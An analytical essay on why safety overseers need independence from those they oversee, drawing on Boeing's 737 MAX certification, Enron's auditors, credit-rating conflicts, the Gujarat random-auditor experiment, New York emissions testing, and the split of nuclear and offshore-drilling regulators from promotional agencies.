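In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about "undue pressure". A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% said they had experienced such pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and confusion between their work for the FAA and their ordinary jobs as Boeing's experts.

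Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, answered that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That is not very reassuring if more than a quarter feared the consequences of doing so. Only about a third of the representatives responded, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Still, about 200 people making findings for the FAA had felt pressure, even if nobody else had.

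Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a visible schedule will crowd out safety work that is hard to measure. Boeing's managers kept the schedule visible with a countdown clock in a conference room, and the company gave Teal stock options as thanks for keeping to it.

FAA managers could also side with Boeing over their own engineers. On the MAX, FAA specialists worried that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. Managers proposed to accept the design unchanged, and at least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel and a review board then agreed with the specialists, but the manager who made the final decision accepted the design anyway. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended against accepting it.

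Another dispute involved a different aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that protected part of the wing from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Neither the rudder cable nor the foil contributed to the two crashes, but both cases show that an expert's independence from the manufacturer is of limited use if the expert's own managers give in to the manufacturer.

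The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote, hoping to make the agency's loyalties clearer. The legislators who negotiated the final bill said they did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did, and many of its staff later thought the old priorities remained. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff replied, and 69% of those who did were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

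The pressure may have continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. It also found that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

### How much of the failure was due to delegation?

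Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that they had followed the established process, but it attributed a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software to gaps in the FAA's guidance and communication. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

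The House committee went further and attributed the outcome to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Whether the FAA was captured is a matter of interpretation, but the international panel and the inspector general also concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS.

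The most direct reason the FAA didn't understand MCAS was probably that Boeing withheld information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how MCAS was built, which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The description was scattered across several documents, and important safety analyses arrived too late to influence the design. Even if the FAA had kept responsibility for reviewing MCAS, it might have missed the danger if it had read only what Boeing sent.

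The panel nevertheless believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The two conclusions are compatible because an engineer who is responsible for a finding can ask for whatever the documents leave out. Delegation took that opportunity away from the FAA, and it meant that the people who saw the problems worked for Boeing and had no easy way to raise them with the regulator. DeAngelo's distinction between discovering a fault and reporting it applies here, because Boeing's representatives had the expertise that defenders of delegation value and discovered the weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes, but did not report them to the FAA.

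Delegation does not explain why FAA test pilots failed to tell their colleagues about the redesign, why managers overruled so many specialists, or why Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might have relied on it as readily as a Boeing engineer did. But only Boeing had the result of the simulator test that contradicted it.

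The committee acknowledged that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. This is a strong reason to require disclosure, which would have cost far less than hiring 10,000 employees. But someone at the FAA also needed the time and authority to act on what Boeing disclosed.

### The 2020 reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each authorized representative at these companies and provide advisers from its own staff. The act makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA. The FAA must also review a maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on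 critical design features.

These changes fixed much of the reporting line, but Boeing still paid the representatives. Two months after the Act passed, the inspector general found that the FAA had not yet put thorough oversight of them in place and concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible, especially through decisions about pay and furloughs.

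By then another MAX had failed in flight. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and Boeing had no record of the work.

This was a production fault, not a design fault, and it complicates the case against delegation. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. The FAA was therefore responsible for the certificate of the Alaska aircraft, which Boeing delivered in 2023. But an inspector looking at a finished cabin cannot see missing bolts behind a wall panel. The FAA's taking over the certificates did little good while it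 depended on Boeing's records of how the aircraft had been built.

After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

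The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The arrangement frees inspectors to watch the aircraft being built and lets the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with its own. But earlier that month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed an ODA representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The alleged pressure came about three years after the 2020 Act took effect.

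### An investigator outside the department

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has no part in certifying aircraft. Congress created it in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so the board depended on the department whose decisions it had to examine. A 1974 law removed it from the department in 1975. Congress reasoned that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

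The board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can belong to the same party. It can demand documents and testimony, hold public hearings and publish its view of an accident's probable cause. Since it did not approve the aircraft, it has no earlier decision to defend. In June 2025 it blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

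The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, write a rule or fine an aircraft maker. The Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. Investigators also depend on the companies they investigate for technical help. The NTSB lets manufacturers help gather facts but not decide the cause. It also cannot recover a record that nobody made, as it found with the door plug. Its separation from the department does not protect board members from the president. Donald Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

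The NTSB's greatest limitation is that it usually starts work after an accident, and the regulator may not learn from its findings. In January 2013 lithium batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. An FAA engineer had earlier proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but managers had left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which decided against it. In its final report, in November 2014, the NTSB criticised flawed assumptions by Boeing, inadequate FAA oversight and poor guidance for the FAA's certification engineers. The FAA was then certifying the MAX, and the House committee later found the same problems in that certification.

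## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

Boeing's representatives were Boeing employees, but in many other fields the overseer is a separate firm that the operator chooses and pays. This "auditee pays" arrangement is usual for company accounts, credit ratings, food safety and pollution checks. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

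### Why the audited company pays

Shareholders own a company but rarely see its books. Seligman (2002), in *No One Can Serve Two Masters*, counts 1.5 million American shareholders in 1930 and 84 million in 1998, nearly 44% of adults. Few of them owned enough to make hiring an accountant worthwhile, and anyone who hired one would have paid for information that helped every other shareholder too. Having the company pay is a sensible solution, because all shareholders then bear the cost in proportion to what they own. But for most of the twentieth century, the managers whose figures the auditor checked usually chose the auditor and agreed the fee.

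Congress could have used government auditors instead. In 1933, while Congress was drafting the first federal securities law, Colonel Arthur Carter, head of New York's society of accountants, urged a Senate committee to leave audits to private firms. Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress chose private auditors, and until 2002 the profession largely supervised itself.

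### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh-largest American company by revenue before it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Its shares fell from $84 to pennies within a year, and employees lost about $1.3 billion in retirement savings. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who made at least $30 million from them. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year.

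Andersen's fees from Enron were about $50 million in 2000, half of it for consulting, according to an article on the legal website FindLaw. The article explains that replacing an auditor is expensive and makes investors nervous, so a company has some reason to listen when its auditor brings bad news. But the company can cancel the auditor's consulting contract without alarming anyone, so it can quietly punish its auditor that way.

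Some of the consulting also meant that Andersen had to check its own work. It earned $5.7 million for advising Enron on the partnerships, and then had to judge whether Enron had accounted for them properly.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written afterwards, the fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In DeAngelo's terms, the firm discovered at least part of the problem but did not report it.

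After Enron collapsed, a committee of its board found that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities, and had not told the board of its concerns about Enron's controls over the partnerships. Andersen's global managing partner, C.E. Andrews, dismissed the committee's report as "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The objection was reasonable, but it also applied to Andersen, which had audited deals it had advised on.

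Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron as investigators approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

The Enron case can't show how much of the audit failure was due to the fees. Andersen had similar arrangements with many clients whose accounts were sound, and it said Enron had withheld information about one of the partnerships. But the fees gave Andersen a strong reason not to press for that information.

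### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, but it limits several of the ways a client could influence an audit.

The Act bans auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. According to FindLaw, the SEC's rules forbid ten categories of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audit. The ban removes income that a client could threaten to withdraw, and keeps auditors from judging their own work. Auditors can still sell some services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

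Partner rotation addresses personal attachment by requiring both the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to hand over to colleagues after five years. This might interrupt the slow build-up of concessions that Moore and colleagues described. But the new partner belongs to the same firm, which still wants the fee and has its earlier audits to defend. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change audit firms as well, according to Duflo and colleagues. Congress only ordered a study of the idea, which also has drawbacks.

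The Act also took the choice of auditor away from managers. A committee of the board now appoints the auditor, sets its fee and receives its reports, and the committee's members can't be managers or take consulting fees from the company. This is an improvement, because managers no longer hire the people who check their figures. But the decision stays inside the company, and directors may be as reluctant as managers to learn that last year's profits were overstated. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor, when it collapsed.

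The last of these changes created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits and check the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can also fine firms and bar them from auditing public companies. In Tirole's model, this means a client has to pay more for an auditor's silence, because the auditor now risks its licence.

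The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, is more independent of those firms than they are of their clients. Only two of its five members can be accountants. Members must work full time and cannot take money from an accounting firm, apart from a fixed pension. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies, so no audit firm can reduce the board's budget by taking business elsewhere.

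### Do inspections improve audits?

Some foreign governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In a study published in 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. He found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and let clients manipulate their earnings less. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

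Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied American audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. They found in 2017 that after inspectors criticised an audit firm's work more heavily, the firm gave more bad reports to clients whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. This is better evidence that audits had improved than an overall rise in bad reports, which could mean only that auditors had become nervous.

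In 2023, inspectors still judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The figure was 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across the profession because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits. Auditors can also reach the right opinion with too little evidence.

Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired several people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One of the leakers was still working at the PCAOB and hoping for a job at KPMG. Some of the firm's partners used the lists to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

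The board has less protection from the government. The 2002 Act let the SEC remove its members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. The SEC dismissed the chairman in 2021. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. In July the chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members. So the people who inspect auditors no longer depend on the auditors, but they can lose their jobs when a new president takes office.

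### Who pays for a credit rating?

Like Enron's auditors, credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, missed the company's problems. They rated its debt as safe enough for cautious investors until four days before the bankruptcy. A Senate committee examined their failure along with those of other private bodies, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

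Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Another is that the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 frightened investors, which made issuers willing to pay for ratings to reassure them. Ratings, like audits, are difficult to charge for because everyone can use the information once it exists.

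For four years, therefore, issuers paid Moody's for ratings while investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference to test whether the source of payment affected the ratings. During those years, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the economy cannot easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

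S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to bring in larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This makes it harder to attribute the increase to an unrelated change at S&P. But the comparison does not establish which set of ratings was more accurate, and S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying.

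Investors have their own interests, since someone who already owns a bond does not want it downgraded. An experiment described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that raters paid by investors favour ratings that suit their clients' positions, although less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but denies that removing this incentive would be enough to make ratings accurate. A payer who wants an accurate rating is better than one who wants a particular rating, but investors do not always want accuracy.

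In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities. They needed top ratings to sell them, because many pension funds and other institutions could buy only highly rated debt. A few banks arranged most of these deals, and an agency that refused a top rating could lose the fee to a competitor. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities, according to the 2011 report of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's employees told the commission that the company had become more focused on revenue and market share after it went public.

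The agencies had also made an honest mistake by assuming in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Many investors and regulators, who had no ratings to sell, believed the same thing. This error is hard to separate from the effect of the fees, but a comparison within one agency helps. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of an agency where one team rated complex debt securities for clients and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the sale, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

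In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge part of their fee in advance, so that they would earn something even if the issuer took its business elsewhere. The Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign a rating agency to each complex security, but the final law replaced this with a study, and issuers still choose their agency. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* points out that rating agencies also still earn money from other services, the kind of side income that Congress restricted for auditors.

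### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers could change the arrangement for some plants, leave it alone for others, and measure pollution themselves. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

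The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed inaccurate reports. In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

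Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
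- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges took their own measurements for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

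Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at plants in the old system. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading in that range would have kept a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

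Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors in the new system reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest or more skilful auditors. The firms knew how to measure pollution but often misreported it when their own clients were paying.

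About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

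The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This makes sense, since the board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did when the board was likely to act on them.

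### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. With only 473 plants, testing each change in its own group would not have produced useful estimates. The parts may also depend on one another. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a lenient auditor will get more work even when a central fund pays a fixed fee, and a reputation for leniency will remain valuable even when someone re-checks the readings. If the auditor gets a higher fee but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the money and invent them as before.

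There is some weaker evidence about the individual parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it had been falling, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump, but nothing similar happened in the old system. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after the colleges re-measured one of their plants, which suggests that the prospect of a second measurement matters by itself.

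Under Gujarat's old law, plants chose their own auditors, and most of the world's audits use some version of that system. A post on the Indian blog gulzar05 (2015) nevertheless called the old system a straw man. The writer saw no need for a long and expensive trial to establish that independent auditors do better than ones chosen by the plants, and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random to small building works. But the writer credited the trial with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

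The board approved the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. The plants pay a fixed amount, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants in Gujarat therefore still pay for their audits but can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee, and this may matter more than changing who pays.

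In August 2025, India adopted national rules for environmental audits (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules require random assignment of auditors and forbid them to audit a project for which they have provided other services. However, they leave fees to later guidelines, and one rule still mentions audits that a project's own developer assigns. If a government official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this provision and the lack of any duty to publish the audits. An official could therefore override an independent auditor's finding without the public learning of it.

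### A fixed price and a choice of inspectors

New York State sets the price of vehicle emissions tests but lets drivers choose which private garage carries them out. During the period of the study, the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on price, they have to offer drivers something else, and most drivers want a pass.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for the car's age, model and mileage, the test year and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The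 first competitor had about three times the average effect.

A garage that fails a car risks losing much more than the price of the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and an owner could spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs for a single car. Bennett and colleagues compare the arrangement to Tirole's model, with the state as principal, the driver as agent and the garage as supervisor. Nobody has to offer a bribe, because the garage gets its reward later in repair work.

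Competitors were not assigned to garages at random, so garages in busy areas might differ from others in ways unrelated to competition. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where competition should make no difference. Some garages test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which the rules made it harder to pass by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. It had a clear effect on older cars.

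New garages responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Most new entrants failed within two years, and they couldn't attract customers with a lower price. Bringing in more overseers may therefore not improve oversight when the operator chooses its overseer, because a new one may find it easiest to win clients by being lenient.

The state did supervise the garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 checks, some under cover, and revoked 66 licences. Stricter standards don't help much either if inspectors can get round them. When one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, according to Pierce and Snyder in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*.

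These findings help fill the gap left by the Gujarat experiment. New York had a fixed price and regular checks on its inspectors, but drivers could choose the garage, and leniency persisted. Gujarat's old system rotated auditors and threatened them with the loss of their licence, and it failed badly. Letting those being inspected choose their inspector seems to be the common weakness, although the two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a proper test.

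### When nobody can take a second sample

In all of these markets, the party choosing the overseer wanted a particular verdict and could try another overseer to get it. Researchers could detect the resulting leniency by comparing the verdicts with other evidence, such as another agency's rating of the same bond or a college's measurement of the same chimney two weeks later. The pollution limit was a number, so researchers could check both measurements against it.

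Few of the most important safety judgements can be checked by taking a second reading. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX could not have been, because it depended on how pilots would respond to a rare failure. Even the PCAOB usually examines the auditor's files rather than repeating the audit, so it can tell whether the work was careful more easily than whether the conclusion was right. Nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy if the right answer becomes known only after an accident, or never.

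Random assignment is also harder for complicated work. A pollution auditor spends about a day at a plant on each visit, but an auditor may need years to understand a large bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. Random assignment also requires enough qualified overseers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas four firms audit most of the largest American companies. There are also few evaluators of advanced AI models, and developers pay some of them. A famous name did not keep Andersen out of scandal, although large, well-known firms have more to lose from one than small firms do and so should be more careful.

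The unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors can also affect an overseer's judgement more when there is no number to check it against. The case for not letting operators choose their overseers may therefore be strongest for complex judgements, even though the best evidence for it comes from tests of industrial and vehicle emissions.

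## Why have governments separated safety regulation from the promotion of an industry?

Public agencies avoid the main weakness of hired auditors, because an oil company or a reactor owner cannot choose its regulator or negotiate the inspector's fee. But governments have often told the agency that regulates an industry's safety to help that industry grow as well. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, and the agencies that regulated nuclear power and offshore drilling had similar duties.

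Combining promotion with safety regulation was practical because, in a new industry, the few people who understand the technology are the obvious choice both to develop it and to judge its risks. But promotion produces results that superiors can count, such as plants licensed or revenue raised, so safety work tends to get less attention, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Officials who have promoted a technology for years may also sincerely believe it is safer than it is.

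When one agency both promotes an industry and regulates its safety, its director can settle conflicts between growth and safety privately, perhaps without noticing. Splitting the agency does not remove those conflicts, but a minister, president or legislature then has to overrule the regulator openly to put growth first.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors. The AEC later lost much of its credibility in a dispute over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. At long public hearings on the AEC's cooling rules, engineers from its own laboratories testified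 that they doubted the rules were strict enough. Critics argued that an agency with a stake in building reactors could not weigh such doubts fairly.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and development and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, according to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*. Safety was one motive, but after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 the government also wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy.

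The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, and four of its first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to Geiger's *The transformation of the NRC* (2026). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first.

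The NRC became stricter after the accident. It stationed inspectors at the plants and demanded better training and emergency planning, and no American power reactor melted down in the next four decades. But it could still be lenient. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let the owner run the reactor until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner expense.

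### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced the safety rules on their rigs. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities.

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. A month later the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had accepted gifts from oil companies in earlier years. One of them had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

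Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, divided the MMS by order, without waiting for Congress. By October 2011 one office collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold the leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement enforced safety rules on the rigs. The department also issued stricter rules on well design and made operators adopt formal safety management programmes.

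The two bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. The national commission on the spill had asked for a stronger safety agency within the department, led by a director with technical expertise and a fixed term. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, the bureau relaxed parts of a well-control rule it had issued three years earlier. Separating the bureau from the leasing office did not protect it from a change of policy by the department's leaders.

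### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 the commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the site. The regulators had also told power companies that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification. The commission described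 NISA, the nuclear safety agency, as a captive of the companies, which used their greater knowledge to delay new rules.

Japan had already promised to keep nuclear regulation separate from promotion. Under Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, each country must ensure "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article also requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. However, it does not require the regulator to be outside the ministry, and countries enforce the treaty only by reviewing one another's reports. In 2007 a visiting team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy office, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

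In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry and run by five commissioners whom parliament must approve. The law bars its officials, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority required every reactor to meet tougher standards before restarting. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. The owner had rewritten geological records it gave the authority.

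Most of the authority's first employees came from NISA, though, and old contacts survived. In 2022 some of them privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the industry ministry before the commissioners had taken up the question. The commissioners, who normally decided by consensus, approved the new rules in February 2023 by four votes to one.

### Did the splits work?

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether a split improved safety. A better test is whether the new regulator refuses things its predecessor would have allowed. By that test, Japan's reform did the most, because NISA had let reactors run without protection against a known danger, while its successor kept them shut for years. Public anger after Fukushima may have contributed as much as the new structure. In the United States, the NRC also tightened its rules most after an accident, which happened four years after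 the split.

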